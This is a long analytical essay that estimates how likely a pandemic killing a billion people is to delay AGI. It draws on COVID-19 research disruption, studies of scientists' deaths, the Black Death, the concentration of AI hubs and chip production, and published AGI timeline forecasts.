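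### AI papers and the chip shortage

AI research kept growing. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, during the first wave of closures. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 6,700 submissions in 2019, 9,500 in 2020, when it met online, 9,100 in 2021 and 10,400 in 2022. Submissions therefore rose about 40% in 2020 but only about 10% over the next two years. The pause could reflect a shortage of projects started in 2020, but researchers sending papers to other conferences would explain it equally well. Submission counts also don't measure the quality of the papers.

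COVID-19 slowed the growth of AI research for a year or two at most. Researchers could access their computers from home, almost all of them survived, and investors had plenty of money to spend. In a pandemic that killed one person in eight, many researchers would die and investors would no longer have plenty to spend. The surviving researchers could still work from home, but only while electricity and data centres kept working.

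Manufacturers shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips in 2021, during the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023, so the shortage is weak evidence that a pandemic reduces total chip production. Worldwide chip sales also rose, from about $412 billion in 2019 to $440 billion in 2020 and $556 billion in 2021, though higher prices explain some of that increase.

Most of the chip shortage came from higher demand. People stuck at home bought computers and games consoles, and companies expanded their data centres. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected a slump. When car sales recovered within months, chipmakers had already promised the capacity to other customers, and building a new plant takes years. Carmakers made several million fewer cars in 2021 than they had planned.

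Outbreaks and lockdowns in Malaysia interrupted chip packaging and testing in 2021. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese plant also stopped production that year, but neither was related to the pandemic. These interruptions lasted weeks or months, and the companies still had their trained staff when they reopened.

A billion-death pandemic would probably reverse the balance between supply and demand. Fewer people would buy cars and phones, which could free capacity for AI chips, while deaths and illness among technicians and suppliers would reduce the plants' output. The chip shortage shows that a small mismatch between supply and demand can take years to clear in an industry that can't expand quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about how many chips a plant could make after losing a tenth of its staff.

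### When researchers die

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. They identified 3,076 small research fields in which these scientists had worked, then compared them with about 31,000 similar fields whose leading figures had survived.

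After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers before the death, so total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers came mostly from other fields, drew on different earlier work and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure and moved in after the death.

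Both studies measure deaths, which makes them more relevant than the surveys of closures, but their results should not be scaled up to a pandemic. A field that loses its leader can recruit from thousands of fields that have lost nobody, but if every field loses 12% of its people at once, anyone who moves to fill a gap in one field leaves a gap in another. The benefit of removing a dominant figure also depends on who dies, and a pandemic would kill junior researchers, technicians and funders as well as star scientists.

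Losses within teams would be common too. If each person had a 12% chance of dying, independently of the others, a team of ten would have a 72% chance of losing at least one member. A surviving researcher with ten regular collaborators would lose 1.2 of them on average. If each death reduced collaborators' output as much as a star's death did in the 2010 study, survivors would publish 6% to 10% less, and total output would fall by 17% to 20%, including the lost work of those who died. This calculation overstates the harm from losing an ordinary colleague, but it leaves out grief, long illness, caring for relatives and broken supply chains, so the true figure could easily be higher.

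Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. The life sciences consist of many small, partly independent groups, whereas expensive equipment concentrates particle physics in a few very large teams. Developing the most capable AI models resembles particle physics because only a few companies have the computing power. Outsiders therefore can't easily take over the work of a team that has broken up, although companies can hire from one another.

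*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) studies losses closer to the right scale. It compares how German science was affected by the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and by the Allied bombing of buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely output normally varies, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of the buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary.

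The scientists were dismissed, not killed, and some continued working abroad, so world science lost less than Germany did. Still, this is the best modern evidence that losing a tenth of the people does lasting damage, and that people are harder to replace than buildings. A pandemic kills people but leaves buildings standing. The comparison may not hold for chip-making, however, because a modern plant costs far more and takes far longer to replace than a 1940s laboratory.

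### Universities and technology after the Black Death

The Black Death is the only well-documented pandemic near or above the required scale. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) review its effects on Europe in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* and accept an average death rate there of about 40%. That average is disputed, but the worst-hit regions certainly lost far more than the required 12% of their people. This evidence covers deaths and the trade disruption that followed.

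Universities recovered quickly. Oxford had 1,192 students in 1320–1339, 1,086 in 1340–1359 (a fall of 9%), and 1,547 in 1380–1399. The fall may look smaller than it was because the 1340–1359 figure includes eight years before the plague reached England. England's population was still far below its earlier level at the end of the century, so a much larger share of people were studying.

More universities also opened across Europe, though in Germany this was partly because a split in the Church led French universities to expel students loyal to the pope in Rome. Literacy in England seems to have risen, and Europe produced more books per person. Books per person overstates the recovery, because if 40% of people die and the number of books stays the same, it rises by two thirds. Medieval universities mainly trained priests and lawyers, and Jedwab and colleagues take their growth as a sign of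 more education rather than more invention.

The wider economy suffered at first, as farmers left crops in the fields and builders stopped work. The figures below cover the first year or two after 1348.

| Region | Output per person | Real wages | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | −6% | about −20% | +27% |
| Northern Italy | −1.5% | +87% for unskilled workers in Florence | +19% |
| Spain | −3.3% | −9% | rapid increase |

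Output per person fell only slightly, but total output must have collapsed. If 55% of people in England died, as Jedwab and colleagues estimate, and output per person fell 6%, the country produced nearly 60% less. Total output matters more for AI than output per person, because designing a chip or training a large model costs the same however many customers are left to pay for it.

Economic historians disagree about why some regions did better later. In one account, survivors prospered because each had more land to work. In the other, smaller markets made it harder to specialise and trade, which lowered productivity. More land per person helps farmers a lot but would barely help a chip company, which would be badly hurt by losing its specialised suppliers. The medieval rise in wages is therefore a weak reason for optimism about AI.

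Egypt's experience of the plague may be more relevant to chip production than England's. English farmers relied on rain and could abandon their worst fields, while Egyptian farmers depended on irrigation works that needed constant maintenance. After the plague, too few people were left to maintain them. Canals decayed, floods followed, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. A chip plant is more like the irrigation works, because each chip must go through hundreds of steps in order and the plant can't skip the steps it has no staff for. It can make fewer chips, but only if enough people remain who understand each step.

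Labour shortages can also encourage invention. The historian Şevket Pamuk argues that high wages encouraged printing, which began in Germany around 1440, by making it expensive to copy books by hand. By the same reasoning, a modern pandemic could raise demand for AI, since employers short of workers would pay more for machines that could do the work.

*Impact of the Black Death on the Adoption of the Printing Press* (Johnson, Taylor and Thomas, 2023) tested this against the rival idea that new technology needs large markets. Liège and Bristol each had about 11,000 people in 1300, but the plague killed 5% of people in Liège and 37% in Bristol. By 1400 Liège had grown to 30,000 and Bristol had shrunk to 10,000, and by 1500 only Liège had a printing press.

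The same pattern held across 169 cities. Plague deaths varied almost randomly from city to city, so Johnson and colleagues used them to isolate differences in population in 1400 that other local advantages had not caused. A population one standard deviation smaller made a city roughly a third less likely to have a printing press by 1500. The loss of customers outweighed any encouragement that high wages gave to printing.

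That result covers where printers set up business and doesn't show whether the plague affected when the press was invented. Workers moved between cities, so the plague could have raised wages across Europe and hastened the invention without causing a measurable difference between cities. The press also arrived about ninety years after the plague, too late to be a useful precedent for anyone who expects AGI within a few decades. Cities also recovered slowly. On average, a city that lost 10% of its people was still 8.7% smaller in 1400, half a century later.

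### From 0.3% of people to 12%

A billion-death pandemic would be about 37 times as deadly as COVID-19. Its effects can't be estimated by multiplying those of COVID-19 by 37, because the 14% fall in scientists' working hours would become an impossible fall of more than 500%. Most of the harm to research in 2020 came from closures and fear, which have a natural limit, and very little came from deaths. Deaths would do a great deal of harm to research in a billion-death pandemic, but no modern pandemic has been deadly enough to show how much.

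The COVID-19 figures are probably a reasonable minimum for the disruption. If a disease killed one in eight people, people would stay at home at least as much as they did in 2020, whatever their governments ordered. New research projects would therefore probably fall by at least a quarter in the first year, as they did across all the scientists surveyed during COVID-19, assuming that those studying the disease started no fewer projects than before. AI research might do better for a while, as it did in 2020, if its data centres kept running.

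Past pandemics don't set an upper limit on how much a pandemic that killed a billion people could disrupt research and chip production. Fourteenth-century Europe kept its universities open after losing perhaps 40% of its people, so a loss of 12% need not end organised research. But most medieval families grew their own food, and no medieval industry depended on thousands of specialised suppliers on several continents, as chip production does. Chip production could fall by about as much as the workforce, or it could stop for years because a few irreplaceable firms had failed.

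## Where AI researchers and chips are, and the chance that a pandemic delays AI

A pandemic that killed 12% of humanity would kill a much larger share of people in some places than in others. The companies and universities that lead AI research are in a few cities, and the chips they use come from even fewer places. The length of any delay to AI would therefore depend partly on which places the disease hit hardest.

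### Where the researchers work

Three quarters of the world's leading AI researchers work in China or the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. In its sample of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, 27% worked in China and 46% in the United States. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that two Beijing universities, Peking and Tsinghua, now top the ranking of institutions. Google came first in 2022.

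Conference papers are a poor guide to who builds the most capable models, because the leading companies publish little about them. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Fifty of the models came from the United States and 30 from China, and no other country had more than five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, Google in nearby Mountain View and Alibaba in Hangzhou. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is headquartered in London.

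Figures for individual cities mostly count companies or money rather than researchers. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* lists 70 of the 500 most valuable AI companies in San Francisco, 44 in New York, 23 in Beijing, 21 in Palo Alto and 19 in London. The Bay Area has at least 122, about a quarter of the total, counting San Francisco, Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara. Gil's *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* looks at private companies in any industry worth more than a billion dollars, and puts 39% of their combined value worldwide in the Bay Area.

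The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which keeps its own database of professionals, reports that more than 65% of AI engineers are in the San Francisco and New York areas. That can only be true of engineers in the United States, because so many others work in China. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* also finds that US AI activity has spread only modestly beyond the main hubs.

One San Francisco district has a quarter of US demand for AI office space, according to *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026). The data come from a company that sells software to landlords, and they cover space that firms are looking for, which may not be where their staff work now.

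London has more than 40% of Britain's registered AI firms, according to *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (2026). *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking record amounts of office space there. Beijing has the two universities and the headquarters of Baidu and ByteDance, and *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) describes it as the place where China's leading AI talent gathers.

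### Where the chips come from

Chip production is more concentrated than research. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia and AMD design. In 2025, TSMC began production at an expansion in the United States, but most of its advanced plants are still in Taiwan. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

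AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Other firms, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, package and test the chips.

Data centres are more widely spread, though the United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country. Germany has 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. A small server hall and a giant AI campus each count as one data centre, so these figures are a poor measure of where the computing power is.

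### How concentration changes the odds

Suppose that the share of people who die averages 12% across places, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that each place's toll is independent of the others. If researchers are divided equally among k places, their expected loss is 12% whatever k is. The standard deviation of their loss is

10 / √k percentage points

because high tolls in some places offset low tolls in others, and they do so more reliably when there are more places. The standard deviation is about 1.4 points for 50 places and 5.8 points for three.

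Turning this into probabilities requires choosing a distribution. The table uses a gamma distribution, in which most places do somewhat better than average and a few do much worse.

| Equal places | Standard deviation of the loss | Chance of losing under 5% | Chance of losing over 10% | Chance of losing over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 27% | 47% | 17% |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 8% | 58% | 9% |
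| 50 | 1.4 points | almost 0% | 93% | almost 0% |

Concentrating researchers in a few places makes both very large and very small losses more likely. Whether it makes a delay more likely depends on how large a loss it would take to cause one. If losing a tenth of the researchers were enough to delay AGI, the chance of a delay would be 93% with researchers spread across 50 places and 58% with three. If it took the loss of a fifth, the chance would be almost zero with 50 places and 9% with three.

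When hubs differ in size, as real ones do, the standard deviation is 10 points multiplied by the square root of the sum of their squared shares. For the 500 companies that Site Selection counted, it is about 2.8 points, the same as for 13 equal hubs. The people working on the most capable models are probably more concentrated than those companies. If 60% of them were in the Bay Area, 15% in London, 15% in Beijing and the rest in ten smaller places, the standard deviation would be 6.4 points, more than for three equal hubs.

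The tolls in different cities would not be independent, however, because every city would face the same disease and wait for the same vaccines. If the correlation between any two places is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.1 points for 50 hubs and 8.2 points for three, so the number of hubs hardly matters. Nobody knows the right correlation for a pandemic of this size. The global toll is also uncertain, since a billion deaths is only the minimum. If Marani and colleagues' power law held without a cut-off, about six in ten pandemics that killed a billion people would kill at least two billion.

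The average loss may also be the wrong measure. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese models following close behind each new American one. If any one of three hubs could finish the work alone, a pandemic would delay AGI for long only if it hit all three badly. If the hubs' death tolls were independent, the chance that all three lost more than a fifth of their people would be about 0.5%.

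A supply chain, by contrast, stops if any irreplaceable part of it stops. If a chip depends on five irreplaceable firms in different places, and each has a 17% chance of losing more than a fifth of its people, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does. If these losses were correlated, both the 0.5% and the 62% would be closer to 17%, but the difference is still a good reason to worry more about chips than about researchers.

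### Whether the hubs would do better than average

AI hubs are rich, and richer places tended to have lower death rates in the 1918 pandemic. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) compared death records in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality on the basis of vital registry data from the 1918–20 pandemic*. They found that the share of people who died varied more than thirtyfold between places, and that income per person explained much of the difference. They estimated that a similar pandemic in 2004 would kill 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries.

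Developed countries had roughly a sixth of the world's people in 2004. If they suffered 4% of a pandemic's deaths, their death rate would be about a quarter of the world average. At that ratio, a pandemic that killed 12% of humanity would kill about 3% of people in developed countries.

That is probably too optimistic. Part of the advantage in 1918 came from better food and housing, which help less against a disease that kills 15% or more of the people it infects. Hospitals in rich and poor countries alike would have far too few beds. Rich countries also have older populations, which raises their average death toll from a disease like COVID-19. Age matters less for AI researchers and chip engineers, most of whom are well below retirement age, but a disease that was especially deadly to young adults, as the 1918 influenza was, would remove that protection.

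Researchers can also isolate themselves more easily than most people, because they can write code and run experiments from home for as long as the network and data centres keep running and they have food. Technicians in chip plants can't work from home. Taiwan is an island and could close its borders quickly, as it did in 2020, but its plants need foreign parts and engineers to keep their machines running.

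San Francisco, London and Beijing all have large international airports, so infected passengers would probably reach these AI hubs early, before doctors knew how to treat the disease. Closed borders would then make it harder to replace the researchers who died. The United States had a net gain of 2,145 leading researchers from other countries in the Carnegie Endowment's study. Closed borders would matter less to it now than they once would have, because Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

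A loss of 5% to 10% of leading researchers seems a better central guess than 12%. This guess is very uncertain, and a toll of 20% or more in the Bay Area would still be quite possible.

### Chips, power and money

During COVID-19, chip plants faced closures and surges in demand, but not many deaths among their staff. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a more severe interruption, a war over Taiwan. They expected that plants could stop for lack of skilled workers, neon gas or spare parts. Moving production elsewhere would take years, because other plants would have no free capacity and would need time to make a new design reliably. A pandemic would leave the buildings intact, but it could cause the same shortages of people and parts in several countries at once.

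Existing AI chips would keep working if production halted. Stanford HAI estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 processors at the end of 2025, and AI companies could move some of them from serving customers to research. But capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and about 60% of the 2025 total was less than a year old. At that rate, a year without production would leave the world with under a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. AI research would continue, but without the growth in computing power that recent progress has relied on.

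Chips also need electricity, so blackouts lasting weeks would slow AI research even if every researcher survived. AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. A data centre can run with few people on site, but it takes many more to run power stations, supply fuel and make repairs. Closed offices and factories would free some electricity, though governments might give priority to hospitals and homes.

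The loss of investment could last longer than the disease. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. Technology still advanced in the 1930s, so the harm was probably smaller than the fall in patents suggests. But AI may be more sensitive to a depression than most research, because new chip plants and data centres need huge sums years before they earn anything.

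A pandemic could also speed AI up. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, expected a global catastrophe to slow research but thought it might draw attention to projects that help people deal with the catastrophe. Governments that urgently need vaccines could pay for AI that designs them, and employers short of workers could buy more automation. This demand would help AI companies only if they could still get chips and power.

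### If people blamed AI

A pandemic could also delay AI through politics if AI had helped to cause it. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame an AI company for millions of deaths. This is a response to the argument that governments would ignore an AI disaster because they did little to prevent another pandemic after COVID-19. The essay's reason is that the public treats a pandemic as a natural event, whereas an industrial accident gives people a company to blame. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did not clearly kill anyone, but according to the essay it led to regulation that made new American reactors uneconomic.

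An AI-assisted pandemic would be harder to blame on AI than a reactor accident is to blame on nuclear power, though the comparison is still useful. A person would probably have released the pathogen, and AI would be one of several things that helped. One commenter on the essay imagined a disaster that some experts blame on AI and others on hackers or poor security, with the public still unsure a year later. The origin of a pandemic can stay in dispute for much longer than a year.

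Other readers doubted that a backlash would stop AI even if people agreed on the cause. Projects could move to other countries or continue in secret. Nuclear regulation restricted civilian power but largely left weapons alone, so governments might similarly ban commercial AI and keep their own programmes. One reader thought regulation would be surprisingly effective if AGI needed specialised hardware that only very large companies could afford, but ineffective if it could run on an old laptop. The hardware is expensive now, and Kokotajlo noted that a few countries could restrict AI research by controlling chip production.

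If nearly everyone blamed an AI company for an epidemic that killed a million people, the backlash might delay AGI for longer than a natural pandemic that killed fifty million. After a billion deaths, governments might accept restrictions on AI that now seem extreme, including an internationally enforced ban. But many governments would also be weaker, and enforcement would compete with food, medicine and public order for staff and money.

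### How much AI research still needs people

AI now does some of its own development work, so losing researchers could delay it less. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

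Suppose that each surviving engineer handles as many changes as before, and that AI continues to make 12% of changes alone. If 12% of the engineers died, the number of changes would fall by 10.6% (88% × 12%), only slightly less than the 12% drop without automation. If only a fifth of changes needed a person, the number would fall by 2.4%.

The 88% probably overstates the dependence on people, because a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that took a week of human work. Each survivor could perhaps supervise more changes, with some loss of quality. But code changes are only part of research, and people also choose which ideas to test, negotiate for chips and decide whether a model is safe to release.

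DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one recent model to more computing power and investment. If those are the main limits on progress, deaths among researchers matter less and interruptions to the supply of chips matter more. Automating more of the research would have the same effect. A laboratory whose AI did nearly all the research could keep working after many of its staff died, but it would depend entirely on hardware that people in other industries make, power and repair.

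### Testing the 10% estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the only detailed published estimate of the chance that pandemics will delay AI. They gave a 10% chance that pandemics would delay AGI, by their demanding definition, past 2043, with natural and engineered pandemics each accounting for half of that chance.

For natural pandemics, they assumed a risk of about 1% a year for an event like the 1918 influenza, which they described as killing about 1% of people. The risk over 20 years is then 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. They lowered this to 5% because the pandemic might be mild, vaccines might come quickly, the delay might be short, or AGI might arrive first. This implies that about 28% of such pandemics (5% ÷ 18%) would push AGI past the deadline.

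The 1% a year came from the original paper by Marani and colleagues, on the assumption that the risk would triple in the coming decades. After the correction to that paper, the tripled risk is one in 292 a year, or 6.6% over 20 years, compared with 2.3% without the tripling. The World Bank simulations imply a higher risk, about 13% for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, so the 18% is high but not absurd.

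For engineered pandemics, they converted three forecasts to a 20-year period. The 2008 Oxford survey gave 2.3% and an XPT forecast gave 2%. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe gave 0.6%, which they multiplied by ten, guessing that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely as one that causes extinction. This gave a range of 2% to 6%. They settled on 5% after considering whether to halve the range, because AGI might come first, and whether to double it, because AI and cheaper biotechnology should raise the risk.

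In their summary, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also put the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills about 1% of people at roughly 3% in 20 years. A pandemic can't delay AGI unless it happens, so the chance of delay can't be 5% if the chance of the pandemic is only 3%. The two figures are consistent only if the 3% is a general estimate and the risk is higher in a world on course for AGI. They do expect a higher risk in that case, and their doubled range is 4% to 12%. At the midpoint of 8%, about 63% of severe engineered pandemics would have to delay AGI past 2043, more than twice the share for natural ones. Engineered pandemics might be deadlier, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't give this or any other reason for the difference.

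The next table keeps their implied shares but uses newer or corrected pandemic risks for the 16 years from 2027 through 2042. The risk of a natural pandemic ranges from the corrected curve's estimate without tripling to the World Bank simulations' estimate. The risk of an engineered pandemic ranges from the estimate of the XPT's superforecasters to that of its experts.

| | Natural | Engineered |
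|---|---|---|
| Original chance of a severe pandemic over 20 years | 18% | 4–12% |
| Original chance that one delays AGI past 2043 | 5% | 5% |
| Implied share of severe pandemics that do so | 28% | 63% at the midpoint |
| Chance of a pandemic killing over 1% of people, 2027 through 2042 | 2–11% | 1–5% |
| Chance of delay past 2043, with the same shares | 0.5–3% | 0.5–3% |

The total is about 1% to 6%, so their 10% looks too high. The shares are the weakest part of both calculations, because no direct evidence supports either share. COVID-19 killed 0.3% of humanity and slowed AI research only slightly, which is a reason to doubt that 63% of pandemics three times as deadly would cause a lasting delay. Their estimate could also be too low, because their list of ways a pandemic could cause delay omits political backlash. They counted regulation separately, with a 30% chance that it delays AGI.

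Their estimate also depends on when AGI would arrive without a pandemic. They expected that if AGI came before 2043, it would come near the end of the period, when even a short delay could push it past 2043. They acknowledge that the estimate would be lower if AGI were due earlier. If it were due at the start of 2032, only a pandemic in the next five years could delay it. That alone lowers the range from 1–6% to about 0.3–2%. The delay would also have to last 11 years to reach 2043, which would make the chance much smaller still.

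For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders halved the chance that pandemics derail AGI, to 5%. They reasoned that AGI development could stop for decades after a pandemic and still finish in time, so only a lasting loss of the ability or the will to build AGI would matter. A 5% chance of such a loss is very high. It is more than the XPT's superforecasters or experts gave for any pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and most such pandemics would probably not end AI development for the rest of the century. Someone who starts from the 10% to 15% in the unweighted Metaculus forecasts and the Oxford survey could defend 5% only by assuming that a third to a half of those pandemics would do permanent damage.

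### The chance of delay after a billion deaths

Most of the risk in those estimates comes from pandemics that kill far fewer than a billion people. If a pandemic that killed a billion people came before AGI, it would very probably delay it. Far fewer new research projects would start, investors would lose money, and at least one important chip supplier would probably struggle to keep working. A delay of at least a year seems about 85% likely. The probability isn't higher mainly because existing chips could keep running, the main hubs might be only lightly affected, and AGI might already be only months away.

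A delay of ten years or more would need a further cause, such as the lasting failure of an irreplaceable chip supplier, a depression as long as that of the 1930s, or an effective ban on AI. Waldinger's evidence from Germany suggests that losing a tenth of scientists does lasting damage, but not that it stops research. A one-in-five chance of a delay that long seems a reasonable guess. The chance should be higher for an engineered pandemic that people blamed on AI, or for one that killed several billion people.

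The table applies these guesses to an annual hazard of 0.1%.

| Pre-AGI window | Billion-death pandemic | It delays AGI by at least a year | It delays AGI by at least ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 30 years | 3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even if every billion-death pandemic delayed AGI, the probability in the first row would be at most 1%. So someone who expects AGI within ten years and gives a 10% chance that a pandemic delays it must think either that most of that chance comes from smaller pandemics, or that a billion-death pandemic in those years is about ten times more likely than assumed here.

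## Whether the pandemic and AI forecasts are consistent

A pandemic can delay AGI only if it happens before AGI arrives, so whether the two forecasts are consistent depends mostly on when the forecaster expects AGI. Some people think AGI is already here, while others expect it in the second half of the century, and they often mean different things by the term.

### When people expect AGI

Some of the earliest dates come from Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The 65% in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) is his provisional estimate. According to The Decoder's *DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, minimal AGI could do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. It would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories.

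Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, now expects AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He means something close to Legg's full AGI. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. The two founders therefore disagree more than they seem to from their dates alone. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Legg's full AGI would follow between late 2030 and late 2033, while Hassabis expects it around 2028 or 2029.

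In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus doubted an earlier forecast of Legg's and objected that matching typical human performance is a much lower bar than the one they had previously discussed. By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. If they are right, a pandemic can no longer delay it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI. Earlier that year, the writer Benjamin Todd had concluded in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost everyone at others.

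About 1,900 people on Metaculus have forecast the date of the first general AI system. In the second half of 2026, their median was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median moves a lot. It was April 2030 in an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026.

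Surveys of researchers give later dates. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date is thirteen years earlier than the one from a survey a year before.

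| Forecast | What has to arrive | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that does typical human cognitive tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Metaculus, late 2026 | The first general AI system | Median November 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
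| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | The same | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |

The XPT figures come from Hadshar, and only five AI experts answered that question. Hadshar also reports a survey after the tournament, in which the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. A straight line between their tournament forecasts for 2050 and 2100, which were about when Bostrom would affirm AGI, gives about 42% for 2070. These forecasts are consistent only if the superforecasters think Bostrom would affirm AGI long before AI could replace most workers. The definition of advanced AI can therefore matter as much for the timing of a pandemic as disagreement about AI progress.

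### How good the AI forecasts have been

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

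Todd's own forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September of that year. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem like these until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

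The panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also expected slower progress. LEAP is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the least optimistic quarter of its experts gave a 30% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's later forecasts of the longest software tasks AI could finish with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were between three and four hours, and AI reached three hours in April.

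These results cover the same kind of people who made the pandemic forecasts, and in one case the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's first results and found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that then happened on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

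The superforecasters' pandemic estimates are not necessarily too low by a similar factor. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology. Two crude rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend, also beat most individual forecasters. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A billion-death pandemic is also unlikely, and the historical record is a sensible starting point for forecasting it.

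The errors matter more for engineered pandemics, which depend on technology, than for natural ones. Someone who expected slow progress in AI in 2022 probably also expected AI to make little difference to biology for decades. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.8% for engineered pathogens more than their 1% for natural ones. How much to change the 0.8% is unclear, because faster AI could improve defences as well as attacks.

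Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. Most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment and economic growth by now. If AI changes medicine and laboratory work as slowly as it has changed the wider economy, early AGI would affect pandemic risk later than its arrival date suggests.

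### When the two forecasts conflict

A forecaster can consistently give a 10% chance of a billion-death pandemic before 2100 and a 95% chance of AGI by the same date. Among 100 equally likely futures, ten would contain the pandemic and only five would lack AGI, so at least five would contain both. That is possible even though such a pandemic would wreck the research and industry that AGI needs, because AGI could come first, or the pandemic could come first and delay AGI by only a few years.

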